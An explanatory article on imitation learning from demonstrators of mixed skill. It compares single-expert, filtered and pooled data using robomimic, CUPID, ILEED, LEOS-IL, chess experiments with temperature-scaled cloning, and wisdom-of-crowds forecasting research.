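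Training a separate policy for each demonstrator doesn't guarantee good policies. For *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) recorded five people collecting coins in a virtual field. Each person made ten eight-minute runs and collected an average of 244 of the 325 coins. The researchers cloned each run separately because they considered the combined data too noisy to help. None of the 50 policies matched the human results. After further training with reinforcement learning, 39 of them beat the human average.

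### One proficient robot operator against six

The robomimic benchmark gives the most detailed comparison in robotics. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people control simulated robot arms remotely with smartphones. For most tasks, one experienced operator recorded 200 successful demonstrations. Six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced) then recorded 50 each, for a total of 300.

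The tasks increased in difficulty from lifting a cube (Lift) to moving a drinks can to a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). In Transport, two arms had to pass a hammer between them, so operators worked in pairs, and the comparison is between one proficient pair and six pairs of mixed ability.

The researchers compared plain cloning with cloning by a recurrent network, which remembers recent observations. They also tried offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of each action from recorded rewards, without new attempts at the task. The next table shows success rates when the learner was given the exact positions of the objects. "BCQ" (batch-constrained Q-learning) is an offline reinforcement learning method.

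| Task | Demonstrators | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Proficient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift | Mixed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Can | Proficient | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Can | Mixed | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| Square | Proficient | 79% | 84% | 50% |
| Square | Mixed | 53% | 78% | 14% |
| Transport | Proficient | 17% | 71% | 7% |
| Transport | Mixed | 11% | 65% | 3% |

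The proficient operator's data never produced worse results than the mixed data, even though policies trained on the mixed data had more time to finish each attempt. But the choice of demonstrator mattered much less when the learner had memory. In Square, the gap between the two datasets was 26 percentage points with plain cloning and 6 with memory. The gap can also depend on what the learner sees. In Transport, it grew from 6 points to 30 when cloning with memory used camera images.

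Each figure is the average of three training runs, using the best version of the policy saved during each run. Picking that version requires many test attempts, which are much slower on a real robot. All the tests used the task in the training data.

### Adding the weaker operators

Mandlekar and colleagues also split the mixed data by operator. The results for Square were:

| Operators | Demonstrations | Average steps per demonstration | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
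|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 185 | 59% | 66% |
| Adequate | 100 | 265 | 27% | 45% |
| Worse | 100 | 357 | 22% | 39% |
| Better and adequate | 200 | 225 | 57% | 74% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 271 | 47% | 73% |
| Adequate and worse | 200 | 311 | 29% | 55% |
| One proficient operator | 200 | 151 | 79% | 84% |

The better operators' advantage can't come from having more data, because the worse operators' demonstrations contained almost twice as many steps. But it could come from consistency. The standard deviation of the worse operators' demonstration lengths was 42% of the average, compared with 25% for the better operators. Because the more skilled operators were also more consistent, the experiment can't separate the effects of skill and consistency.

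Adding the worse operators' 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100 lowered the success of plain cloning by 12 points but raised that of cloning with memory, which uses a recurrent network, by 7. A company would therefore keep the weaker data only if it used the recurrent network. The 7-point gain is less certain than the 12-point loss, because the three training runs varied a fair amount. Both methods did better with the proficient operator's 200 demonstrations than with any mixture of the same size, so a company that could choose who recorded the second hundred should still prefer a good operator.

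Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people don't act only on what they currently see. Memory may also help the network follow one operator's method instead of switching between several mid-attempt.

### What makes a demonstration useful?

Robotics researchers have since developed many ways to choose demonstrations automatically. According to the review in *TUCO* (2026), some methods measure properties of the recordings, such as consistency, while others estimate how each recording affects the trained policy.

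One method of the first type is in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025). Mutual information measures how much the situation reveals about the action:

mutual information = variety of actions overall − unpredictability of the action once the situation is known

A high score requires both variety and consistency. An operator who always moves the same way scores low for lack of variety, and one who moves at random scores low because the situation doesn't predict the action.

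The method CUPID instead measures which demonstrations led the policy to succeed or fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, describe these steps:

1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations and let it attempt the task.
2. Estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions the policy took.
3. Give the demonstration credit for actions in successful attempts and subtract credit for those in failed attempts.
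4. Keep the demonstrations with the highest totals and train a new policy on them.

A mathematical tool called an influence function makes the estimate in step 2, which avoids training a new policy without each demonstration in turn.

Agia and colleagues tested both methods on robomimic's mixed data. The mutual-information method kept the demonstrations with the best human quality ratings, but CUPID's selections produced policies that were as good or better. Combining CUPID with a quality measure worked best, and in three of five comparisons it beat a filter that used the human ratings directly. Human ratings are evidently an imperfect guide to which demonstrations help a policy.

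The value of filtering also depended on the task. In Transport, the combined method did very well with less than a third of the demonstrations, and Lift needed only about 15%. In Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. With plain cloning, however, training on the third of the Square data that came from the better operators had worked better than training on all of it (59% against 53%). Agia and colleagues used a diffusion policy, a newer type of network that can represent several ways of doing a task, so it may have gained more from the extra demonstrations and been harmed less by the disagreement between operators.

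*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also used an influence-based method to select demonstrations. A real robot trained on the selected demonstrations grasped a banana in 86.7% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method.

### Which differences between people matter

Demonstrators can differ in their path or their speed. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that different paths are useful strategies, while different speeds mostly confuse the learner. Many robot policies predict several movements at once, which is called action chunking. Suppose one operator moves the arm 1 centimetre per step and another moves it 2. After ten steps along the same path, one arm has moved 10 centimetres and the other 20, so the policy must learn two different predictions for the same situation.

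The researchers built a model that removed the speed differences but kept the different paths. Performance improved by 15%, about as much as it would have with 2.5 times as much pre-training data. This is good evidence that consistency can matter separately from skill, because the correction didn't require better operators.

They also compared three training sets of equal size: one from a limited number of settings, one from the tasks most relevant to the test, and one from the full range of tasks and settings. After further training on the test tasks, the robots scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46 out of 1, respectively. Breadth helped even though the broadest set contained fewer examples of the skills in the test. The test included new objects, new surroundings and visual distractions, so it measured some generalisation.

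Even a novice's consistency depends on what they see. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, asked 18 novices to make a simulated robot hand put a mug in a box. Some saw the hand's real shape. The others saw only points at its joints and fingertips, with either all the points highlighted or just those on the thumb and index finger. The group with only the thumb and index finger points highlighted succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 of 600 for the group that saw the real shape, and was also the most consistent novice group on four of five measures.

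Their demonstrations nevertheless produced the worst policy of the three novice groups when the policy received the scene as a cloud of 3D points. That policy had a 46.3% success rate on the same mug-and-box task the novices had performed. When the policy instead received the positions of the hand's joints and fingertips and of two points on the mug, the same demonstrations produced the best policy, with 57.3% success. The two policies also processed their inputs differently, so the change in inputs may not explain the whole reversal. But the demonstrators and their recordings were the same, so ranking the demonstrators alone could not have predicted both results.

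### Tests in changed conditions

Agia and colleagues designed one task so that the usual strategy would stop working. A robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and moving it first. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, an invisible change that made sliding unreliable.

The policy cloned from all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. Filters that favoured quality didn't help, because the pick-up movements varied more and so looked like worse demonstrations. CUPID shifted the training data towards picking up the bin and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. All the demonstrations had succeeded, but the more consistent strategy failed in the new conditions.

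CUPID had an important advantage over a filter that uses only the recordings, because it also used test attempts in which the original policy failed with the altered bin. The result shows that a few test attempts in the new conditions can help a designer choose demonstrations, but not that CUPID could have predicted the problem without them.

An earlier study, *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (Rana, Chen and colleagues, 2020), compared demonstrators' experience more directly. Nine people, three each with low, medium and high experience of robots, moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to reach, push, press and write. The researchers trained four older motion-learning methods on each person's demonstrations and ran every model from four starting positions, three of them outside the usual range of the demonstrations. They filmed 720 runs in all, and online workers rated each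 one.

Robots taught by highly experienced people got significantly better ratings than those taught by people with low experience. Those taught by people with medium experience did not differ significantly from either group. The benefit of experience was similar for all four learning methods, unlike in robomimic. Ratings generally fell as the robot started further from its target, but the analysis averaged over starting positions, so it doesn't show whether experience helped more in unfamiliar ones.

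Giammarino and colleagues also moved the coins and let each coin-collecting policy train for another two million steps. Afterwards, 28% of the policies that had been trained only by imitation collected more than 70% of the coins, compared with 98% of those that had already had reinforcement learning in the original layout. Earlier reinforcement learning helped far more here than imitation alone, although the test measured how quickly the policies adapted, since all of them could learn from the new layout.

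### When failures are worth keeping

Cloning copies mistakes, but offline reinforcement learning can learn from them because the rewards show how each attempt ended. It can also combine the good parts of several imperfect attempts. Kumar and colleagues studied when these advantages make mixed data more useful than the same amount of expert data.

Learning from rewards can have an advantage over cloning the expert if the robot starts from different positions than the demonstrator did, or if only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many routes but has to line up carefully with a narrow doorway. Cloning trains it to match the expert everywhere, while with rewards it can learn that most small differences in the open room don't matter.

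Imperfect data can help more on long tasks, provided it includes enough of the situations that a good policy would encounter. The upper limit on the policy's shortfall then grows with the square root of the task's length, whereas for cloning from expert data it grows in proportion to the length. Making a task four times as long doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

In three simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared cloning with CQL (conservative Q-learning), an offline reinforcement learning method that gives low value estimates to actions the data doesn't support:

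| Task | Cloning from expert data | CQL from expert data | CQL from noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close one drawer, open another and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The "expert" in these tasks was a hand-written program, and the noisy data included failed attempts by a less reliable version of it. Each method received the same amount of data. Changing the learning method helped, but changing the data as well helped much more. The table doesn't include cloning from the noisy data, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on using rewards.

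The results with human experts were mixed. On four tasks with a simulated robot hand, carefully tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78% against 71%) and worse at opening a door (79% against 86%). The two were about equal at turning a pen, and both failed completely at moving an object to a target. Because these datasets came from experts, they don't show whether noisy human data would help as much as the noisy program's data did.

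Robomimic gives reason for doubt, because CQL trained on the mixed group's data succeeded in less than 1% of attempts at Square, while cloning with memory reached 78%. Mandlekar and colleagues also ran a deliberately easy test, in which one operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, putting the can in the bin once and throwing it away once. The rewards clearly showed which attempt was better, yet CQL succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 70% for cloning with memory. A method that combined memory with value estimates reached 75%.

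Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since Kumar and colleagues found that untuned CQL often did no better than cloning. The source of the data probably also matters. In robomimic's Lift task, BCQ beat plain cloning by 91% to 65% when the data came from a partly trained computer program, but it had no such advantage with human data. The evidence for keeping failed attempts is strong for some machine-generated data but weak for human data.

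To use offline reinforcement learning, the delivery company would also need a reward for every recorded shift, and the obvious one is parcels per hour. The method would then favour rolling through stop signs for the same reason the company's ranking does.

### Findings and confounds

The next table shows what else differed in the main comparisons. "Unknown" means that the study didn't separate or measure that factor.

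| Comparison | Result | Amount of data | Consistency | Coverage | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurin and colleagues: top 5% of Atari games against all | Higher scores in five games, but below random play in two | Lower | Unknown | May include more late play | Higher scores, partly luck |
| Kanervisto and colleagues: the same filter with pure cloning | Large gain in Q\*bert, no clear gain in Ms. Pac-Man | 10% to 18% of frames | Unknown | Unknown | Higher scores, partly luck |
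| Kanervisto and colleagues: three perfect Doom players | Clones scored from 4 to 11 | About equal | Unknown | Unknown | Equal by score |
| Kanervisto and colleagues: three Deathmatch players against one | Pooled data won | About three times as much | Unknown | Probably wider | Mixed |
| Mandlekar and colleagues: better against worse operators in Square | 59% against 22% with plain cloning | Equal number, fewer steps | Higher | Unknown | Higher |
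| Mandlekar and colleagues: worse operators added to better ones in Square | 12 points lower with plain cloning, 7 higher with memory | Doubled | Lower | Probably wider | Lower on average |
| Shi and colleagues: full range of tasks against limited settings | 0.46 against 0.33 | Equal | Unknown | Wider | Same pool of operators |
| Shi and colleagues: speed differences removed | 15% improvement | Equal | Higher | Paths kept | Same operators |
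| Yamaguchi and colleagues: same demonstrations, different policy inputs | Worst of three groups became best | Equal | Same recordings | Same recordings | Same people |
| Agia and colleagues: quality filters with an altered bin | Kept the strategy that failed | Reduced | Favoured | Few pick-up examples | All demonstrations succeeded |
| Rana and colleagues: high against low experience | Better ratings | Equal | Unknown | Similar starting positions | More experience |
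| Kumar and colleagues: CQL from noisy data against cloning a scripted expert | 86% to 92% against 15% to 33% | Equal | Lower | Wider | Lower, with rewards added |

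## Combining many demonstrators instead of picking the best

Pooling several people's recordings sometimes worked better than using one person's, as in the Deathmatch task. Besides adding data, pooling can help because people make different mistakes, so the group's most common choice can be right even when many members are wrong.

### Eleven ordinary drivers against one expert

Suppose a building has two entrances, and each driver picks the right one 60% of the time, independently of the others. If three drivers vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

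0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

For N voters who are each right with probability p, the same reasoning gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for language models, where developers have one model answer a question several times and keep the most common answer.

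| Voters | Each right 40% | Each right 60% | Each right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 78% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

An expert who is right 70% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of three ordinary drivers, but less accurate than a vote of eleven. A vote of three such experts is more accurate than the vote of eleven ordinary drivers. If most people are wrong about something, voting lowers accuracy, as the first column shows.

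The drivers' errors also have to be independent. Suppose a navigation app shows the wrong entrance at a quarter of the buildings, and every driver trusts it. At the other buildings, each driver is right 80% of the time, so each is still right 60% of the time overall. Eleven of them reach 74%, almost as good as before, but adding more drivers can never raise that above 75%.

Majority voting keeps or drops an exploit based only on how many demonstrators use it. If 4% of drivers roll through stop signs, a policy that copies the majority will always stop. If 60% roll through, that policy will never stop, whereas one trained by ordinary cloning would still stop 40% of the time.

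Training a model further towards its majority answer doesn't necessarily help. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses methods that reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 75% of the time and samples 32 answers per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most common through ten rounds. This result applies to a model adapting to one question in isolation, and training on many questions together can do better.

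### Turning a cloned policy into a vote

Nobody has to hold an actual vote, because a cloned policy already stores roughly how often the demonstrators took each action. A designer can make the policy favour the most common action by lowering its temperature, τ, a setting that changes how the policy picks from its own probabilities:

new probability of a = π(a | s)^(1/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

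At τ = 1 the policy's probabilities stay the same. If the policy gives one entrance 60% and the other 40%, it picks the first 69% of the time at τ = 0.5, 98% of the time at τ = 0.1 and practically always at τ = 0.001. The designer can change τ without retraining the policy.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, in their setting, cloning alone can't beat the best demonstrator. They assume unlimited data and demonstrators who are all equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. The policy with the lowest cloning loss then gives each action the average of the probabilities the demonstrators give it. Its expected reward is therefore the average of their expected rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. For example, a policy cloned from one driver who is right 70% of the time and ten who are right 60% of the time is right about 61% of the time.

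Lowering the temperature breaks this link because the policy no longer reproduces the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most probable action would also do so. This works, for example, with a single demonstrator who usually acts well but sometimes acts at random, or with a group whose members each act well in different situations and at random elsewhere.

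A higher temperature is sometimes better than the lowest one. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* reports that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose drivers are right 80% of the time at two-thirds of buildings and 40% of the time at the rest. One driver is right 67% of the time on average, and nine voting together are right 74% of the time. A very large crowd is right only 67% of the time, because it is always right at the easy buildings and always wrong at the hard ones. At a temperature near zero, a policy cloned from a large dataset behaves like the very large crowd. At τ = 0.5, it would be right 73% of the time.

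### Chess from players rated up to 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next characters in a written list of moves, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

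At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Neither clearly surpassed the players it was trained on unless the temperature was low. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

A weak player can make sensible moves for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If other weak players blunder in different positions, the most common move in each position is often sound. The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first network's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 23% to 30%.

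Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network gained so little because its demonstrators were too alike. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. To check, they measured the entropy of the players' moves, which is high when many different moves are common in the same position. It was highest in the games by players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those by players rated up to 1500.

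This is suggestive, but the comparison has only three datasets and covers only positions that appeared more than 100 times, mostly from openings and endgames. Entropy can be high both when players make varied blunders and when they choose varied good moves, but voting can correct only the blunders. Another possible explanation is that a fairly small network playing without a board can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from.

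An earlier chess program, Maia, showed a similar effect. Its developers trained a separate version to predict human moves in each range of ratings, using about 12 million Lichess games per range. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated around 1100 was rated 1487 in fast games. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing it to facing a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

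Zhang and colleagues don't claim that low temperature produces moves or ideas beyond human ability. It removes errors from what the demonstrators already do.

### When each person knows something different

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect with invented facts, so they knew exactly what each demonstrator believed. They created simulated experts that wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places, then trained a small language model on those paragraphs.

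In the first test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. The experts were mostly wrong, but their wrong answers were scattered. If 20 people name the true capital of a fictional country and the other 80 name dozens of other cities, the true capital still gets the most votes.

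Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also studied experts who write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. Across both fields, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that simply copies the proportions is right in

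0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%

of cases. It beats both people without any change of temperature, because the two no longer have an equal say on every question. The requirement is that whoever knows more about a question also tends to write more about it. In simulations where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, models trained on enough of these experts answered nearly every question correctly.

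The hardest test required combining facts that no single expert knew, such as where a person was born and which language people speak there. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Writing out the intermediate step raised this to more than 60%.

These results depend on conditions the researchers built into the data, such as independent errors among the experts in the first test. A delivery company has less control over its data. Drivers who know a district well will supply most of the recordings from it, which helps, but bad drivers will still be recorded at the junctions they handle badly.

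### Estimating who is good at what

A system can also estimate which demonstrators to trust. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that learns a policy while estimating the demonstrators' expertise. The recordings must be labelled by demonstrator, but they don't need scores or rankings.

When there is a fixed set of actions, ILEED assumes that demonstrators act like this:

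probability of an action = ρ × its probability under the best policy + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation. At ρ = 1 they follow the best policy, and at ρ = 0 they choose at random. With four possible actions and ρ = 0.6, they take the best action 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% of the time.

To let expertise vary between situations, ILEED gives each situation a list of numbers for the skills it requires, and each demonstrator a matching list for the skills they have. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and converts the total to ρ, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy and both lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions follow no pattern ends up with a low ρ, so their recordings have little influence on the policy.

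ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7% and a maximum of 60%. The settings included simulated grid worlds and robomimic's Square task. In Square, ILEED succeeded more often than cloning by a network with memory when trained on data from the two worst operators (47% versus 39%) or the two best (73% versus 66%). With data from all six operators, both methods succeeded 78% of the time, which is slightly surprising because the full group has the widest range of skill for ILEED to detect.

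The evidence that the method can identify expertise by situation comes from a simulation. Three programs each mastered one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. A policy trained on all three programs scored 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for the best program. When the programs acted well half the time outside their speciality, the best program scored 0.90 and the policy scored 0.86. In the other experiments, including those with human data, letting expertise vary by situation didn't help.

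ILEED does not need most demonstrators to be competent. In one grid world, a single demonstrator acted well 99% of the time and nine others acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 there, while ordinary cloning scored 0.18. But the method relies on bad demonstrators making random errors, which don't form a consistent alternative to the good demonstrator's behaviour.

ILEED can learn the wrong action when most demonstrators consistently make the same error. Suppose 60% of drivers always roll through stop signs and 40% always stop. If ILEED treats rolling through as the best action, it fits 60% of the drivers perfectly and has to model the rest as choosing at random. Each random choice between two actions adds 0.69 to the loss, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.28. Treating stopping as the best action gives 0.6 × 0.69 ≈ 0.42. On this decision alone, ILEED would therefore treat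 rolling through as correct and rate the law-abiding drivers as having no expertise.

### Five questions for an expert

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, published in November, criticise ILEED for treating bad actions as random. Their method, LEOS-IL, assumes instead that every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behaviour, one good and one bad, in different proportions. The method works like this:

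1. Guess what share of each demonstrator's actions is good.
2. Using those shares, train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and convert its predictions into the probability that the action is good.
3. Recalculate the shares from these probabilities, and repeat.
4. Ask an expert to check the labels on five actions.
5. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, with the probability that an action is good as the basis for the reward. Keep updating the network as the policy practises.

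The first three steps can separate two kinds of behaviour but don't show which is good, so the method needs the expert's answers. If most of the labels the expert checks are wrong, the method swaps "good" and "bad" everywhere. In the experiments, asking the expert one question worked about as well as asking five.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. When the demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, LEOS-IL earned at least twice as much reward as every competing method that used the same unlabelled data. It also beat those methods in a harder test, where the share ranged from 5% to 15%. LEOS-IL had an advantage over ILEED and ordinary cloning because it could practise, while they learned only from recordings. But it also clearly beat methods that practised.

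All six demonstrators were artificial. The researchers made them by mixing actions from a fully trained program with actions from an earlier version of it, so the data matched the method's assumption of two kinds of behaviour. Real delivery drivers differ in many ways at once, so the method might separate city from suburban driving instead of careful from reckless driving, and five questions might not reveal the mistake.

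### Going beyond the best demonstration

Some methods use differences in quality to infer what would be better still. T-REX starts with demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to give each demonstration a total reward, R, so that the better of any two tends to get the higher total:

P(A ranks above B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much of this reward as possible. Suppose three recorded deliveries include one, two and three wrong turns, and are ranked from best to worst in that order. The network may learn to lower the reward for each wrong turn, and the policy can then learn to make none, although nobody demonstrated a perfect route.

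D-REX produces the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrations, runs the cloned policy with increasing randomness, and ranks the resulting behaviour on the assumption that more randomness makes it worse. Beliaev and colleagues point out that both methods need a simulated environment, whereas ILEED learns from recordings alone.

Extrapolation can extend a bad trend as easily as a good one. If the company ranks shifts by parcels per hour, and the higher-ranked shifts include more rolling stops, the network may learn to reward rolling stops. The policy could end up rolling through every stop sign, which even the fastest driver didn't do. The 1/q limit on filtering doesn't apply here, because this method also extrapolates beyond the demonstrations. D-REX doesn't use the company's score, but it still treats the cloned policy's usual behaviour, including any exploit that most drivers use,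 as better than a randomised version.

### One expert, a few or everyone

For estimates and forecasts, psychologists have compared picking the best person with averaging several people's numbers. If one person guesses 5 too high and another 3 too low, their average is only 1 too high. Averaging removes less of the error when both are too high, so the benefit depends on people being wrong in different directions.

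In the main study, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick recommend a compromise between following one expert and averaging everyone. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Soll, 2013), a summary of a talk on the research, describes the method as ranking people by recent performance and averaging the judgments of the top five. Across 90 datasets from economic forecasting and psychology experiments, this worked well in a wide range of conditions and was more dependable than either alternative.

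An early draft, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, gives figures for part of the data. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average individual's, with people ranked by their whole record so far:

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best person | 25% | 10% |
| Average a small top group (2 to 10 people) | 42% | 24% |
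| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |

Averaging the small group and averaging everyone both clearly beat following the best person. The difference between the two methods, averaged over all group sizes, was not statistically significant, although in the laboratory data, averaging the seven best people did significantly better than averaging everyone.

The demonstrator with the best record can perform poorly afterwards. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal in late 2005, but Sohn's growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd.

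The research suggests these rules:

- Follow one expert if people differ greatly in skill and there is a reliable way to tell who is best. When someone's heart stops in a restaurant, the other diners should look for a doctor and not take a vote.
- Include everyone if people are about equally skilled, or if their records are too short to tell them apart, provided that their errors differ.
- Choose a few if records identify the better people but not the single best one. This is probably the most common case, and it limits the damage from choosing one person wrongly.

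A company could also give better performers more weight instead of leaving the others out. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, describe this as an option when people have established records and stable accuracy. Weights can also reflect more than skill. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a system that learned to combine several language models' answers used information about which models tended to make different errors, rather than only deferring to the best models.

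Forecasts are easier to combine than actions. If one driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another waits behind it, a policy that averages their steering and speed could hit the lorry. The policy has to choose one of the two manoeuvres, so voting suits driving better than averaging.

The rules also assume that the score measures the goal. When it doesn't, selecting a few people and then following their majority can be worse than either step alone. In the earlier example, 4% of all drivers broke traffic rules, but 48% of the fastest 50 and 86% of the fastest ten did. Suppose the rule-breakers always roll through stop signs and the others never do. At a very low temperature, a policy cloned from all 1,000 drivers would almost always stop, and one cloned from the fastest ten would almost never stop. A policy cloned from the fastest 50 would stop, but only because 26 of them do. If two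 more rule-breakers had replaced two of those 26, it would roll through nearly every sign.
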